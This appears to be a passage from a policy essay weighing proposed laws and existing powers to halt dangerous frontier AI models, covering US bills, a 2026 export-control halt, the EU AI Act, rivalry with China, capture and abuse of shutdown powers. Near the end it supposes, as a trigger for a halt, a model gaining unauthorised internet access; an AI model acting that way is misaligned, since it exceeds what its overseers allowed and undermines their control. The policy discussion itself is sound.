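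The emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most of the act's other measures would not take effect for 18 months. At METR's latest doubling time, models' time horizons would grow 32-fold before then. The bill is still a discussion draft, with one Republican among its three sponsors.

Under the proposed American AI Security Act, the National Security Agency would review certain models before release, within 30 days or at most 60. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline. That protects companies from indefinite delays, but an understaffed agency would let models through without a completed review. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the leaders of Senate negotiations have been drafting another bill, which would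 let the federal government block unsafe models but override state AI laws.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft uses nearly the same damage and casualty figures as the FRONTIER Act but makes a halt much harder to order. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for a suspension, and no other part of the government could stop a model's development, deployment or internal use. Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent danger to the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

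### Powers governments already have

Even without these laws, the US government has already forced a company to withdraw models. US export controls stopped access to Anthropic's two most advanced models on 12 June 2026, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access resumed the next day. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) attributes the order to national security concerns.

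Ten days before the June halt, Trump had signed an executive order that described a voluntary testing framework and stated that it didn't authorise mandatory licensing. The halt showed that the government could act quickly, but it wasn't a circuit breaker. No trip level had been published beforehand, and companies couldn't tell what would lead to another order or how to avoid one. The halt also affected only access to finished models, so Anthropic could have continued training their successors.

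The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission more clearly defined powers, which came into force in August 2026. If an evaluation raises serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can tell the developer to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall its model in the EU. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. But the act generally exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission has no clear power to stop a training run, especially one in the United States.

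### Rivalry with China

Trump's main reason for resisting limits is the race with China. "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot," he said on the day of the accord, according to AP's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as he gathers with tech executives*. If the lead is that large, though, the United States could probably halt briefly without losing it. The AI Futures Project argues that the country could take about a year of breathing space and speed up again if China was about to take the lead. A halt might even preserve the lead, because American companies can't yet protect their models against theft by a foreign state. China could soon steal any advance they make before their security improves.

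The AI Futures Project accepts that slowing down at home would gain at most a year or so, whereas an international agreement could gain years or decades. Such an agreement looks distant. Ynet reports that the Chinese state-aligned newspaper Global Times dismissed Amodei's September plan as a Cold War tactic meant to hold China back. Even if China wanted an agreement, each side would need proof that the other had stopped. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) outlines technical measures that could make a coordinated halt possible, but presents them as a starting point for research.

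Alaga and Schuett considered the worry about China overblown, partly because they thought Chinese companies' fear of the Communist Party's reaction gave them less incentive to build frontier language models. That reason looks weak now that Chinese developers make the best openly available models, which are only months behind those of the American leaders. A national halt of a few weeks or months still fits within that lead, but one without an end date probably doesn't.

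### Capture by the large companies

David Sacks, one of Trump's senior technology advisers, told the companies that if they really wanted to slow down, they should do so without asking permission. He thought demanding a legal framework for coordination could look like blackmailing the public and the political system. Other critics quoted by ynet suspect that large companies want rules that will keep out small competitors and openly available models. The suspicion has some basis. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended an August White House meeting on frontier AI regulation, while smaller developers were unhappy that the government was keeping its rules private.

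A halt power can avoid burdening small companies by covering only the largest developers. The Kill Switch Act covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and only companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Because of the revenue test, a well-funded company that sells nothing could build a dangerous model without being covered. Training cost alone would be a better test, since few small companies can spend $100 million on a single model.

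Capture can also mean weak rules. A coalition of advocacy groups led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate in September to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards. It also wanted independent audits and for states to be allowed to go further than federal law. Those demands address Sacks's suspicion, because companies that only wanted to write their own rules would gain nothing from them. By contrast, OpenAI still opposed direct government regulation of models in the summer and preferred independent industry organisations, according to Inc. Russia.

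### Misuse of the power to stop

The government could use the power to stop a dangerous model against a company the president dislikes. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who considers emergency shutdowns among the easiest powers to abuse. Bullock thinks this could justify the weaker shutdown power in Anthropic's draft, even for people who take safety seriously. Anthropic has particular reason to worry, because the Trump administration had barred it from the Pentagon four months before the June order. Zvi replies that Anthropic seems to worry more about rules against itself than about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone.

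Both concerns are reasonable, and combining the two bills could address them. The Commerce Secretary could impose a short provisional halt, as in the FRONTIER Act, and a judge would have to approve any extension. A court could examine the evidence within 45 days, though not in an afternoon. The secretary would also have to publish the finding and apply the same test to every company's models, so that a judge could see whether a rival with similar results had avoided a halt.

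Rules based on quantities leave less room for favouritism. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use a minimum share of their computing power to serve customers. A 100% share would halt training but let companies keep selling access to their existing models. A 70% share, with another 25% reserved for safety research that companies must publish, would leave only 5% for improving capabilities. An auditor could more easily prove that a company had broken this rule than that an official had judged its risks unfairly. However, the rule treats careful and reckless companies alike.

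### Arbitrary levels

The FRONTIER Act's threshold for a halt is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, while the Kill Switch Act applies after 10 deaths. Their damage figures differ by a factor of ten. No calculation shows that either pair of numbers is right, and the FRONTIER Act's figures come from disclosure laws, such as California's SB 53, that had a different purpose. A company might reasonably object to losing months of work because an official expected 51 casualties instead of 49.

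That difference will rarely decide a case, because the uncertainty in any forecast of an AI disaster is far larger. The main dispute will be over the word "imminent". A secretary who waits for strong evidence that a catastrophe is close will usually order the halt too late. The bills would work better with a second, lower threshold based on something measurable, such as a model gaining unauthorised internet access or passing a specified hacking test. Crossing it could trigger a short halt and an outside assessment, and the figures for deaths and damage would apply only to longer halts.

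Congress could require a regulator to set those lower levels, publish its reasons and review the levels every few months, as the SAFE AI Act's power over growth in capabilities would allow. The levels would still be partly arbitrary, but every company would know them in advance, and none could change them on its own.
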